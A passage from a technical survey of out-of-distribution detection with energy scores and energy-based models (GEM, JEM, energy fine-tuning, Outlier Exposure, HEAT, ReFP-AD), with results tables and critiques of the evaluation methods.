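Morteza and Li (2022), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the same algebra to show that the logit energy can fail to follow the density even when the class probabilities are exact. Their remedy is GEM (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement), which replaces the logits with Mahalanobis distances:

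GEM(z) = log Σ_c exp(−½D_c(z)²).

This is the log-likelihood of a mixture with equal weights and a tied covariance, up to a constant. It uses means and a covariance estimated from the features, so it doesn't depend on the network's logits. Subtracting ½zᵀΣ⁻¹z from the network's log-sum-exp would be unreliable, because the network's logits may differ from the discriminant logits by some g(x).

If the classes are Gaussian, share one covariance and are equally common, a threshold on GEM accepts exactly the same inputs as a threshold on the true density of the features. Morteza and Li call GEM optimal in this sense. When the classes are not equally common, they weight the terms of the sum. Müller and Hein found that real features often depart from these assumptions.

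On the same network and OOD datasets that Liu and colleagues used, GEM did much better than the logit energy with CIFAR-100 as ID and had mixed results with CIFAR-10:

| Detection score | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit energy | 33.0% | 0.919 | 73.6% | 0.796 |
| Nearest-class Mahalanobis distance | 37.0% | 0.932 | 57.0% | 0.827 |
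| GEM | 37.2% | 0.932 | 57.0% | 0.827 |

GEM and the nearest-class distance perform almost equally well, so the advantage on CIFAR-100 comes from using Gaussian distances instead of logits, not from summing over the classes.

Morteza and Li also prove an upper bound on the average of Σ_c exp(−½D_c²) over OOD inputs that follow a Gaussian with the same covariance. For each class, let α be half the Mahalanobis distance between the class mean and the OOD mean. An OOD input within α of the OOD mean must be at least α from the class mean, so it contributes at most exp(−α²/2) for that class. Any other OOD input contributes at most 1. As the OOD mean moves away from the class means, nearly all OOD inputs lie within α of the OOD mean, and the bound goes to zero.

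The bound is very loose in high dimensions. With 512 features, OOD inputs lie about 22.6 from their own mean, so almost none are within α until the means are more than 40 apart. When the means are 20 apart, the bound equals the number of classes, which the sum can never exceed, even though GEM would already separate the two groups almost perfectly.

Their simulations are more informative. They placed the class means in perpendicular directions at equal distances from the OOD mean, and FPR95 rose with both the number of dimensions and the number of classes. The squared distances explain why. When each class mean is 10 from the OOD mean in 512 dimensions, an ID input's squared distance from its own class mean averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32, while an OOD input's squared distance from any one class mean averages 612. The OOD input's squared distance from the nearest class mean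 is smaller, because chance brings it closer to some means than to others. It averages about 581 with 10 classes and 562 with 100, so adding classes narrows the gap between ID and OOD inputs. Going from 512 to 1,000 dimensions leaves the gap the same but raises the standard deviation from 32 to 45.

### Training the logits as a density

Training can also determine g(x). In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) use the logits to define a joint density of images and labels, p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x))/Z. Summing over the labels gives a density p(x) whose energy is the logit energy at T = 1. Dividing the joint density by p(x) gives the usual softmax probabilities. They call the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM.

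JEM maximises

log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x).

The first term is the ordinary classification objective. The second requires Langevin samples from the model. Adding g(x) to the logits now changes the objective, so training constrains g(x).

Grathwohl and colleagues split the objective this way so that they could compute the classification term exactly, without sampling error. When they trained the density of images within each class instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.9% to 30.1%. A standard Wide ResNet reached 95.8%, but much of JEM's shortfall may come from training without batch normalisation, since removing it alone lowered the standard network's accuracy to 93.6%.

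The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset. All rows except the last come from Grathwohl and colleagues. The last comes from Liu and colleagues, who used a smaller Wide ResNet.

| Model and detection score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, log-density | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| JEM, log-density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, maximum softmax probability | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
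| JEM, gradient of the log-density | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier, maximum softmax probability | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary classifier, logit energy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

JEM's density avoids Glow's reversal on SVHN, but it detects OOD images less well than either JEM's own class probabilities or the logit energy of an ordinary classifier, even though the ordinary classifier wasn't trained to model density.

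The images that JEM generates suggest two reasons. Within each class, the images with the highest density showed a centred object on a white background, while those with low density had colourful backgrounds. JEM thus seems to assign higher density to simple images, as flows do. The density also differed greatly between classes, and the 100 generated images with the highest density were all cars. This makes a single threshold unreliable in the same way that wrong cluster weights do.

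Part of the difference between classes may come from the sampler. Like Du and Mordatch, Grathwohl and colleagues kept their chains in a replay buffer. They found that recently started chains almost always produced images of frogs, while long-running ones almost always produced cars, a sign that the chains had not converged.

The gradient score in the table is minus the length of the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the image. Grathwohl and colleagues reason that an image outside the typical set may have a high density that falls quickly around it, which would make the gradient large. This fits the thin, dense regions described earlier, but not a standard Gaussian, which has zero gradient at the peak and a gradient of length about 55 at a typical sample in 3,072 dimensions. The score would therefore rank the peak as the most in-distribution point. The good results thus depend on the shape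 of JEM's density, and the same score had an AUROC of only 0.27 for Glow on interpolations between CIFAR-10 images.

JEM also took about 36 hours to train on one GPU, with 20 Langevin steps per update, and training regularly diverged. Occasionally the buffer supplied a sample with far higher energy than the rest, and its gradient overwhelmed the others. Clipping the gradients or ignoring such samples either failed to stabilise training or made the model worse. Grathwohl and colleagues instead restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a new random seed, lowered the learning rate, or doubled the number of Langevin steps.

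*Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (Sustek, 2023) attributes the instability to poor samples, which unbalance the contributions of real and generated inputs to the gradient. It proposes a procedure that balances them. *JEM++* (2021) keeps JEM's objective but changes the training procedure to improve accuracy, stability and speed. Researchers still use JEM, for example in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), partly because it works with any classifier architecture.

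### Training the logits against outliers

If suitable OOD images are available, no sampling is necessary. Liu and colleagues fine-tune a trained classifier on its usual loss plus two penalties:

- (max(0, E(x) − m_in))² for each ID image, which is positive when the energy is above the margin m_in;
- (max(0, m_out − E(x)))² for each outlier image, which is positive when the energy is below the margin m_out.

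With m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, for instance, training pushes the energies of the two groups to be at least 18 apart. Liu and colleagues first tried penalising only the difference between the energies, but the energies themselves drifted. They chose the margins using a validation set.

They fine-tuned the classifier for ten epochs on outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, excluding any that also appear in CIFAR. This barely changed its accuracy. They compared energy fine-tuning with Outlier Exposure, an earlier method that trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on outliers. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the average FPR95 on the six OOD datasets was 3.3% for energy fine-tuning and 8.5% for Outlier Exposure. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the averages were 47.6% and 58.1%, respectively.

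Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what the fine-tuned energy estimates. At a given input x, let r be the probability that x is an ID image rather than an outlier. For an energy between the margins, the expected penalty is

r(E − m_in)² + (1 − r)(m_out − E)²,

which is smallest when E = r·m_in + (1 − r)·m_out. The best energy is therefore a weighted average of the margins. It falls in a straight line from m_out to m_in as r rises from 0 to 1.

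By Bayes' rule, r increases with the ratio of the ID density to the outlier density, so an ideally fine-tuned energy ranks inputs by this ratio, just as a classifier trained to tell ID images from outliers would. Fine-tuning can achieve this without changing the class probabilities, because it only has to change g(x), which the classification loss does not constrain.

This ratio is the best possible detection score only if the test data resemble the outliers used in training. Using a plain density as the score corresponds to training against uniform noise, and Bitterwolf and colleagues consider this one reason plain densities perform poorly on images.

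They tested the methods with OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as the outliers. The joint discriminator in the table is an extra output that separates ID images from outliers while the rest of the network learns the classes. The values are FPR95:

| ID / OOD | Ordinary classifier, softmax | Energy fine-tuning | Outlier Exposure | Joint discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 47.9% | 10.4% | 9.6% | 4.7% |
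| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 76.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 75.5% | 39.5% | 47.4% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 80.6% | 92.8% | 84.6% | 95.3% |

Training on outliers greatly improved far-OOD detection, but on the near-OOD pairs energy fine-tuning did worse than the original classifier. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the fine-tuned model accepted 92.8% of CIFAR-10 images, hardly better than the 95% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.2% to 73.5%.

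The density ratio probably explains this. Both CIFAR datasets come from the Tiny Images collection, whereas OpenImages pictures are larger photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. A network can separate ID images from these outliers by the style of the collection, and the other CIFAR dataset shares that style, so it looks in-distribution. When Liu and colleagues took their outliers from Tiny Images instead, fine-tuning raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.87 to 0.94.

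Outlier Exposure suffers less from this problem because its detection score also depends on the classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that, with ideal training, its top class probability is

1/C + r(p_max − 1/C),

where p_max is the top probability that an ideal classifier would give if it knew that the image was ID. If the network wrongly takes an OOD image for ID, uncertainty about its class can still lower the score.

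This dependence can also cause errors. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin, with poker chips as outliers. One side of the coin varies by country, and the other is the same everywhere. For a photograph of the common side, the classifier should give every country equal probability, but Outlier Exposure trains it to give the same output for a poker chip. Outlier Exposure therefore can't separate the coins from the chips, whereas the fine-tuned energy can. When nobody knows what OOD inputs to expect, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend multiplying r by p_max, which still separates the coins from the chips and also uses the classifier's uncertainty.

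## How trained energy-based models perform as detectors

Training logits against outliers requires outlier images, whereas an EBM trained by the likelihood gradient generates its own negative examples. Because of these negative examples, researchers hoped that EBMs would avoid the likelihood reversal seen in flows, which can assign higher likelihood to outliers than to in-distribution data.

### Early results on CIFAR-10

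Du and Mordatch trained an EBM on CIFAR-10 without labels and compared it with Glow and with PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN. Their AUROCs, now mainly of historical interest, were:

| OOD images | PixelCNN++ | Glow | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Textures | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Images of a single colour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Uniform noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
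| Blends of two CIFAR-10 images | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The EBM did better than the other models on SVHN, but it did slightly worse than chance on textures and much worse on single-colour images. All three models detected uniform noise perfectly. Excluding the noise test, the EBM's average falls to 0.53, so it reduced the reversal but was not a useful detector.

Du and Mordatch suggest that negative samples remove low-energy regions that don't belong to the data. They also point out that a flow, unlike an EBM, has to stretch one connected distribution over the data, which leaves density between separate clusters.

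Du, Mordatch and two colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.91 on SVHN in *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy Based Models* (2020), and attributed the gain to a sampler that explores the modes more efficiently during training. But *Learning Energy-Based Models in High-Dimensional Spaces with Multi-scale Denoising Score Matching* (2019) reports that an EBM trained on CIFAR-10 gave SVHN lower energy than its own training images. Denoising score matching uses no negative samples, so both results fit the view that negative samples matter for detection. They also show that a flexible energy function doesn't by itself prevent a model from giving out-of-distribution images lower energy than its training data.

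### Three training methods on images and tables

Elflein and colleagues tested whether EBMs have a general advantage by comparing them with normalising flows and with the logit energy of an ordinary classifier. They trained the EBMs by contrastive divergence, VERA and sliced score matching. As ID data, they used CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST and two tabular datasets, Segment and Sensorless Drive. They held out one or two classes from each tabular dataset as OOD data, and also made artificial OOD inputs from noise, constant values and unscaled images with pixel values up to 255.

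Their metric is average precision with ID as the positive class. If ID and OOD inputs are equally common, a random ranking scores 50%. A completely reversed ranking still scores 1 − ln 2, or 30.7%, and several of their results have exactly this value.

Energy-based models trained with contrastive divergence had 62.9% higher average precision than the logit energy, compared with 55.0% higher for VERA and 36.4% higher for score matching. These are relative changes, so going from 40% to 65% would count as 62.5%. Relative to normalising flows, the changes were only 11.9%, 4.3% and −4.3%, respectively.

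Even the small advantage over flows depends on how one averages. The table gives plain averages of average precision, calculated from the paper's full results:

| Detector | Natural images (8 pairs) | Artificial images (6 pairs) | Tabular data (6 pairs) | All 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's logit energy | 60.2% | 43.2% | 34.5% | 47.4% |
| Normalising flow | 60.3% | 80.6% | 98.9% | 78.0% |
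| EBM, contrastive divergence | 55.6% | 81.3% | 93.8% | 74.8% |
| EBM, VERA | 62.8% | 66.7% | 90.0% | 72.1% |
| EBM, score matching | 55.4% | 60.0% | 72.7% | 62.0% |

By this measure, flows slightly outperform every EBM. The EBMs improve greatly on the logit energy only on artificial images and tabular data, where the logit energy often ranks OOD inputs above ID ones. On natural images, only VERA beats the classifier, by less than three points.

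Results also varied greatly between runs. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, contrastive divergence scored 60.7 ± 24.6%. A run that far below the mean would score about 36%, which is worse than chance, while one equally far above it would score about 85%. The score of a single trained EBM, including Du and Mordatch's 0.63, is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on this pair.

Elflein and colleagues selected models using OOD validation images. They used images from CelebA and CIFAR-100 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and from MNIST and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) for models trained on FashionMNIST. Results on these datasets should therefore be optimistic, but contrastive divergence still scored only 43.9% on CelebA, 50.5% on CIFAR-100 and 31.7% on MNIST.

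### What the energy responds to

To find out why EBMs do badly on natural images, Elflein and colleagues made noise images smoother by averaging the noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels. An EBM trained without labels gave the smoother images higher density, as flows do, but one trained with labels did not.

Changing FashionMNIST images step by step to increase their density under the EBM trained without labels made different kinds of clothing almost indistinguishable. The images mostly kept their class when the same was done with the EBM trained with labels. The energy learned without labels therefore seems to depend mainly on local pixel patterns, which very different objects can share.

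This suggests that the EBM needs help to pick out features that matter to the class. Elflein and colleagues tried two ways of supplying it. In one, they added the classification loss, which turns the EBM into a JEM. In the other, they trained an ordinary classifier first and fitted the EBM to its features. The table shows plain averages over the natural OOD datasets, again calculated from the full results:

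| Training method | CIFAR-10: pixels | CIFAR-10: with labels | CIFAR-10: on features | FashionMNIST: pixels | FashionMNIST: with labels | FashionMNIST: on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive divergence | 57.1% | 48.9% | 84.1% | 53.0% | 91.8% | 90.5% |
| Score matching | 51.8% | 55.7% | 79.4% | 61.4% | 92.6% | 96.6% |
| VERA | 56.2% | 56.1% | 78.7% | 74.0% | 98.8% | 84.6% |

The paper reports that labels improved detection of natural OOD data, including the held-back classes in the tables, by 29.61% on average. The gain on images came from FashionMNIST. On CIFAR-10, labels helped score matching slightly, made no difference to VERA and hurt contrastive divergence.

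Fitting the EBM to features improved detection on both image datasets, by an average of 53.65% on natural images. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the score with contrastive divergence rose from 60.7 ± 24.6% to 97.4 ± 1.2%, and most of the variation between runs disappeared. The classifier's logit energy averaged only 55.8% on the five natural datasets. The classifier's features evidently contain much more information about OOD inputs than its logit energy captures.

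However, an EBM trained on a classifier's features can use only the information those features retain. When trained with contrastive divergence, it ranked every unscaled image above every CIFAR-10 image. With VERA, average precision on noise fell from 100% to 36.2%. The average result on artificial images still improved by 10.98%, so these failures are not visible in the average.

A third remedy is to narrow the network. Elflein and colleagues inserted a layer after each block that reduced the number of channels to a fifth, so that the network had to discard redundant detail. They report gains on natural images for all three training methods, but the headline figure of 20% for contrastive divergence overstates the evidence on CIFAR-10. Performance rose from 60.7% to 78.0% on SVHN but fell from 76.2% to 63.5% on Textures, and the average over the five natural datasets dropped slightly.

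### Density that grows away from the data

Training with labels lowered average precision on artificial inputs by 11.74%. Elflein and colleagues traced this drop to the weight of the classification loss. When they gave the loss a high weight, the model's density grew exponentially as inputs moved away from the training data.

The cause is the same as for the logit energy, which can keep falling with distance from the data. If the log-density rises by one nat per unit of distance, an input ten units farther out has a density about 22,000 times higher. The classification loss encourages this increase because larger differences between logits make the classifier's predictions more confident.

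The results on noise fit this explanation. With FashionMNIST as ID, adding labels to VERA lowered average precision on noise from 79.3% to 33.7%, which means the ranking of ID data and noise was almost completely reversed. With contrastive divergence, average precision fell only from 100% to 97.8%, probably because some of the chains used in training start from noise.

Elflein's thesis, which covers the same experiments, proposes the Energy-Prior Network to improve behaviour far from the data. The network uses the joint energy of an image and a class to set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible class probabilities. It can then distinguish an image that resembles two known classes from one that resembles none. Training doesn't require OOD images.

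### Choosing harder negative samples

Uniform noise is an easy negative example. An EBM trained against it learns to reject noise, which Glow and PixelCNN++ already do. It learns more about realistic OOD images when its negative samples also look realistic.

The normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues (2021) finds such samples by using an autoencoder's reconstruction error as the energy. Ordinary training lowers the error on ID images but doesn't keep it high elsewhere. For example, if the data lie on the horizontal axis near the origin, an autoencoder that compresses points in a plane to their first coordinate reconstructs them perfectly, but it also reconstructs the point (100, 0) perfectly. Treating the error as an energy adds the missing term of the likelihood gradient, which raises the error on samples from the model.

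A first Langevin chain searches the space of codes, the decoder turns the result into an image, and a second chain starts from that image and refines it. This starting point makes the negative samples useful, because they are images that the autoencoder reconstructs well and would otherwise accept by mistake.

Manifold projection-diffusion recovery, published in 2023, starts its chains closer to the data. It encodes a training image, adds noise to the code and decodes it, which changes the image's content rather than adding pixel noise. The EBM then learns to recover the original, as in diffusion recovery likelihood. Both methods depend on the autoencoder, since their chains will rarely visit OOD images that its decoder can't produce.

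*Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (Zemouri, 2026) uses an autoencoder during sampling. Each cycle runs ten Langevin steps, passes the sample through the autoencoder to make it look more like a digit, and runs ten more steps. Both the EBM and the autoencoder train on the refined samples.

The reported gains in image quality should be treated with some caution. Zemouri trained the model 13 times on MNIST and applied four rules for choosing a checkpoint, and the main comparison lists the best values among the resulting 52 candidates. The ordinary autoencoder had only 13 candidates. If results varied normally around the same average, the best of 52 independent values would be about 2.3 standard deviations better than average, and the best of 13 about 1.7. Checkpoints from one run are not independent, so the real advantage is smaller. One of the four rules also selects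 checkpoints using the image quality measure reported in the comparison. The improvement over the ordinary autoencoder is far too large for selection alone to explain, but the best result from many runs is not a reliable estimate of what a user would get from a single run.

### One model at different stages of training

A detector's performance can change greatly even within a single run. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models*, repeated the original JEM experiment on CIFAR-10 and measured the energy's AUROC against SVHN during training. The two runs differed only in their random seed:

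| Epoch | 25 | 45 | 65 | 85 | 105 | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.486 | 0.424 | 0.558 | 0.418 | 0.568 | 0.497 (epoch 115) |
| Second run | 0.348 | 0.338 | 0.544 | 0.522 | 0.580 | 0.608 (epoch 120) |

In the first run, the model ranked house numbers as more in-distribution than photographs at epoch 85. At epoch 105 its ranking was correct but weak, and it then fell back to chance. Its classification accuracy stayed between 92.1% and 92.9% from epoch 65 onwards, so accuracy would not have revealed these changes.

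Grathwohl and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.67 for this pair from one model. Knopov's replication used the same architecture, dataset and detection score, which makes it the most direct comparison available. It matched their accuracy to within half a percentage point but not their AUROC. Knopov compares their result with 0.568 and 0.608, the highest AUROC measured in each of the two runs. The averages over the measured checkpoints from epoch 65 onwards are 0.51 and 0.56.

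Both runs then collapsed, at epochs 116 and 122, when the loss rose at least a thousandfold within one epoch. Two more runs with a different sampler, which alternates noisy and noise-free steps, collapsed at epochs 115 and 132. About ten epochs before collapse, the two samplers gave almost the same average AUROC over five OOD datasets, 0.702 and 0.708. These averages include resized LSUN, where artefacts make detection easier. On CIFAR-100, all four models scored between 0.62 and 0.64, whereas the ordinary classifier in Liu and colleagues' tests reached 0.87 using the energy computed from its logits.

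Knopov also ran each test image through 20 sampler steps before measuring its energy. This lowered the AUROC in every comparison, for example from 0.568 to 0.500 against SVHN at epoch 105 of the first run. A likely reason is that the sampler also moves OOD images towards low energy, which removes the energy difference used for detection.

### Energy or the size of its gradient

The gradient of the energy, which detected OOD images better than JEM's density did, is another possible detection score. Lendering, Akdag and colleagues (2026), in *ReFP-AD*, use it to find defects in manufactured products:

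1. DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, converts each small patch of the image into 1,536 features.
2. The detector standardises the features with the mean and standard deviation for that category of product.
3. A rectified flow, a network that moves points along learned paths, maps the features to an approximately Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction.
4. An EBM trained by persistent contrastive divergence assigns an energy to the result, and the length of the energy's gradient is the patch's detection score.

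The third step makes sampling easier. If features vary 100 times more in one direction than in another, Langevin sampling with steps small enough for the narrow direction takes roughly 10,000 steps to cross the wide one. According to Lendering and colleagues, earlier EBMs such as manifold projection-diffusion recovery avoided this problem by compressing the features to fewer dimensions, which loses detail.

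The detector used one model for all categories and had an image-level AUROC of 0.986 on the 15 categories of MVTec-AD and 0.973 on the 12 categories of VisA. Lendering and colleagues report improvements of up to 10.8 percentage points over earlier EBMs that also used a single model. These results provide little evidence about the CIFAR experiments, because the task here is to find local damage to a familiar product, the features come from a much larger pretrained network, and the detector is given the product's category.

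It is also unclear how much of this performance comes from the energy. Even without the EBM, the distance from the origin after the third step was a strong baseline, although the EBM helped on difficult categories. That distance amounts to a single Gaussian in the flow's coordinates.

If training adds a wrong constant to the energy of a whole cluster, a detection score based on the gradient stays the same within that cluster. This could help when one model covers 15 categories. But halfway between two equal Gaussian clusters, the energy is high and the gradient is exactly zero, so the midpoint gets a perfectly normal score.

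The training objective favours the gradient score too. Lendering and colleagues penalise the squared length of the gradient on normal training data, which directly lowers the detection score of normal inputs. Good results with this model therefore don't show that the gradient score would beat the energy in an EBM trained without the penalty.

### A transformer trained on ImageNet

The transformer EBM of Lee and colleagues shows how a much larger model performs. They compared its energy with DiT and SiT, two transformer models that generate images by diffusion and by a related flow method. The table gives AUROCs with ImageNet as ID:

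| OOD dataset | Transformer EBM | DiT | SiT | SiT with feature alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.904 | 0.777 | 0.733 | 0.780 |
| Textures | 0.687 | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.438 |
| Places365 | 0.636 | 0.669 | 0.621 | 0.481 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.640 | 0.505 | 0.513 | 0.500 |
| Average | 0.717 | 0.598 | 0.573 | 0.549 |

The EBM has the best average, but its score on iNaturalist raises that average considerably, and it averages 0.654 on the other three datasets. It generates better images than DiT when neither model uses guidance to sharpen its samples, yet DiT is better at detecting images from Places365.

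DiT and SiT don't output an energy, so Lee and colleagues scored them with a procedure that other researchers had developed for detecting anomalies with diffusion models. A different procedure might change the gap between these models and the EBM in the table.

Lee and colleagues also train the EBM to make its internal features resemble those of a pretrained vision network, so it doesn't learn from ImageNet alone. This alignment doesn't guarantee better detection by itself, since SiT with similar alignment did slightly worse on average than plain SiT. It therefore may not explain the EBM's advantage, though the results on classifier features suggest it could.

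### Tabular data

Tabular data has far fewer dimensions than images, so sampling is easier. *Revisiting Energy-Based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Niimi, 2026) tests a deep Boltzmann machine, an older kind of EBM in which a record connects to layers of hidden on-off units. The detection score is the energy computed with each hidden unit replaced by an estimate of its average value.

The first dataset, Bank Marketing, contains customers of a Portuguese bank, and the anomalies are the 11.7% who took out a deposit. The second, NSL-KDD, contains network connections, 10% of which are denial-of-service attacks. The AUROCs are averages over 20 random seeds:

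| Detector | Bank Marketing | NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Boltzmann machine | 0.713 | 0.995 |
| Autoencoder | 0.731 | 0.993 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.685 | 0.984 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.659 | 0.767 |
| Boltzmann machine and autoencoder combined | 0.745 | 0.995 |

The last row averages the two detectors' rankings. The combination was significantly better than either detector alone on both datasets, though by only 0.002 over the autoencoder on NSL-KDD. Combining the autoencoder with any of the other seven baselines either didn't help or made it worse. The energy therefore seems to contain information that reconstruction error does not.

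Repeating the test over 20 seeds makes these averages more reliable than most of the image results, but the design still favours the EBM on Bank Marketing. Niimi chose the number and size of its hidden layers by comparing AUROCs on that dataset with a single seed. The five candidates ranged from 0.608 to 0.737, and the chosen one averaged only 0.713 over 20 seeds. NSL-KDD is a fairer test because it wasn't used to make this choice, but almost every method does well on it.

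The detectors also scored the full dataset, including the normal records used for training, so the AUROCs may overstate performance on new records. The comparison leaves out normalising flows, which did best on the tabular datasets in Elflein and colleagues' tests.

Niimi divides each numerical column into about five bins before training. This keeps every input within a finite set, so the energy can't fall without limit far from the data. But a value far above anything in the training data falls into the same bin as an ordinary high value, so the detector can't tell them apart.

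Subtracting the entropy of the hidden units from the energy used here would give a closer estimate of the log-density, but Niimi found that it made detection worse. The entropy tends to be larger for anomalies, so subtracting it cancels part of the difference in energy between anomalies and normal data.

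## Correcting a Gaussian mixture with a learned energy

A Gaussian mixture rejects everything sufficiently far from the training data, but real features often don't have the shape it assumes. An EBM can follow almost any shape, but it can miss clusters or give low energy to regions that its training never reached. Lafon and colleagues combine the two in a detector called HEAT. They model the features z of a frozen classifier as

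p(z) = q(z) exp(−E(z))/Z,

where q is a class-conditional mixture with a tied covariance and E is a small neural network. The detector rejects inputs for which −log q(z) + E(z) is high. If E is zero everywhere, this is just the mixture. Otherwise, E should be positive where the mixture overestimates the density and negative where it underestimates it.

Suppose one class contains two groups that follow the earlier mixture 0.5 N(−3, 1) + 0.5 N(3, 1), so its fitted Gaussian is N(0, 10). The ideal correction is log q(z) − log p(z), which is 3.3 at 0 and −0.9 at 3. It makes the density 28 times lower at 0, midway between the groups, and 2.5 times higher at 3, the centre of one group.

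### Training the correction

Lafon, Rambour and Thome (2024), in *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a simpler version that corrects a single mixture. Its abstract nearly matches that of Lafon, Rambour and Thome's *HEAT*, a workshop poster from 2022, so this companion paper seems to describe an earlier stage of the work. Training has four steps:

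1. Fit the mixture to the ID features, then keep it fixed.
2. Draw starting points for Langevin chains from q.
3. Run the chains on the summed energy, −log q(z) + E(z).
4. Update the network to lower E on ID features and raise it on the final samples, with a penalty on E².

The chains use the summed energy because the samples should come from the corrected model. The mixture's energy doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the update uses only E.

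Starting the chains from q also makes poor mixing between clusters less harmful. The mixture's weights are the class shares, so the right proportion of chains starts in each class. Even if no chain crosses to another cluster, the likelihood gradient doesn't raise or lower any cluster's energy as a whole, and the penalty pulls any such shift towards zero. Each cluster therefore keeps the correct weight that the mixture gave it.

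The penalty also limits the size of the correction. Suppose that ID features have density p_d at some point and samples have density s, and that a penalty of strength α applies to both. The loss at that point is (p_d − s)E + α(p_d + s)E², which is smallest when

E = (s − p_d) / [2α(s + p_d)].

The best E therefore always lies between −1/(2α) and 1/(2α), however badly the mixture fits. The companion paper uses α = 10, so E lies between −0.05 and 0.05. It also applies a temperature of 1,000 to the mixture's energy, which in effect divides squared Mahalanobis distances by 1,000. On the original scale, the correction can change the difference between two inputs' squared distances by at most 100. For inputs with 512 features that follow the mixture, squared distances have a standard deviation of 32. The network can reorder inputs near the data, but it can't correct a squared distance that is several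 hundred too large.

This limit applies only where training supplies features or samples. Elsewhere, the mixture's energy grows with the square of the distance, while the output of a network of piecewise linear units changes at most linearly, so the mixture's energy eventually dominates. But in these experiments every feature vector has length 1, so no two are more than 2 apart. An input can be far away only in Mahalanobis distance, by deviating in directions where the ID features hardly vary.

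The chains run for only 20 steps, with a noise scale that falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. If those figures are standard deviations, the noise moves a chain by about 0.06 in total, so the final samples are almost draws from q unless the energy is extremely steep. With such samples, the network mainly learns to tell ID features from samples of the mixture, which is closer to noise-contrastive estimation than to a full likelihood fit. The summed energy can still give a useful ranking, but it may not be an accurate log-density.

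### Nine clusters in the plane

Lafon, Rambour and Thome illustrate the mixing problem with two-dimensional data. They place nine cross-shaped clusters on a three-by-three grid and fit an EBM, a Gaussian mixture and a corrected mixture. Both mixtures recover all nine clusters, but the EBM has difficulty covering them all.

The mixture finds all the clusters without the network, so the correction mainly improves their shape. A Gaussian can't represent a cross, because it fills in the corners between the arms. On a single cross, the corrected energy follows the arms closely near the data and becomes smoother farther away.

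The experiment shows that an EBM can miss clusters that a mixture covers easily. But it presents only pictures and doesn't measure how much probability each model gives to each cluster. It also doesn't show whether an EBM would still miss clusters if its chains started from training data, which would put starting points in all nine clusters.

### The mixture, the EBM and their combination

The HEAT paper compares all three models on the features of a ResNet-34. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over six OOD datasets except in the last row:

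| Test | Mixture | EBM alone | Corrected mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 as ID | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 as ID | 0.813 | 0.795 | 0.821 |
| CIFAR-100 against Textures | 0.924 | 0.845 | 0.922 |

The corrected mixture has the best average on both ID datasets, but it improves on the plain mixture by less than one point. On Textures, the EBM alone is eight points worse than the mixture, and adding the mixture back closes nearly all of that gap, so the corrected model's performance on this dataset comes mostly from the mixture.

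The mixture also needs much less data than the EBM. When Lafon and colleagues used only 10% of the CIFAR-100 training data, or 50 images per class, the EBM's average AUROC fell by 12 points and the mixture's by 0.3. As an earlier example showed, a tied covariance estimated from 5,000 images in 512 dimensions is inaccurate, but it is evidently still good enough for ranking. The correction network in the companion paper has four hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 3.7 million parameters, while the covariance has 131,328.

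The companion paper's results are less favourable to the combination. It calls the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet near-OOD, LSUN and Places365 mid-OOD, and Textures and SVHN far-OOD. The table gives FPR95, with each group averaged over its two datasets:

| ID | OOD | Mixture | EBM alone | Corrected mixture | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 51.8% | 44.5% | 47.5% | 45.3% |
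| CIFAR-10 | Mid | 46.8% | 33.5% | 41.0% | 37.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 7.0% | 15.7% | 8.7% | 16.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | All six | 35.1% | 31.3% | 32.4% | 32.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 84.2% | 80.9% | 82.9% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mid | 86.2% | 85.3% | 85.2% | 85.8% |
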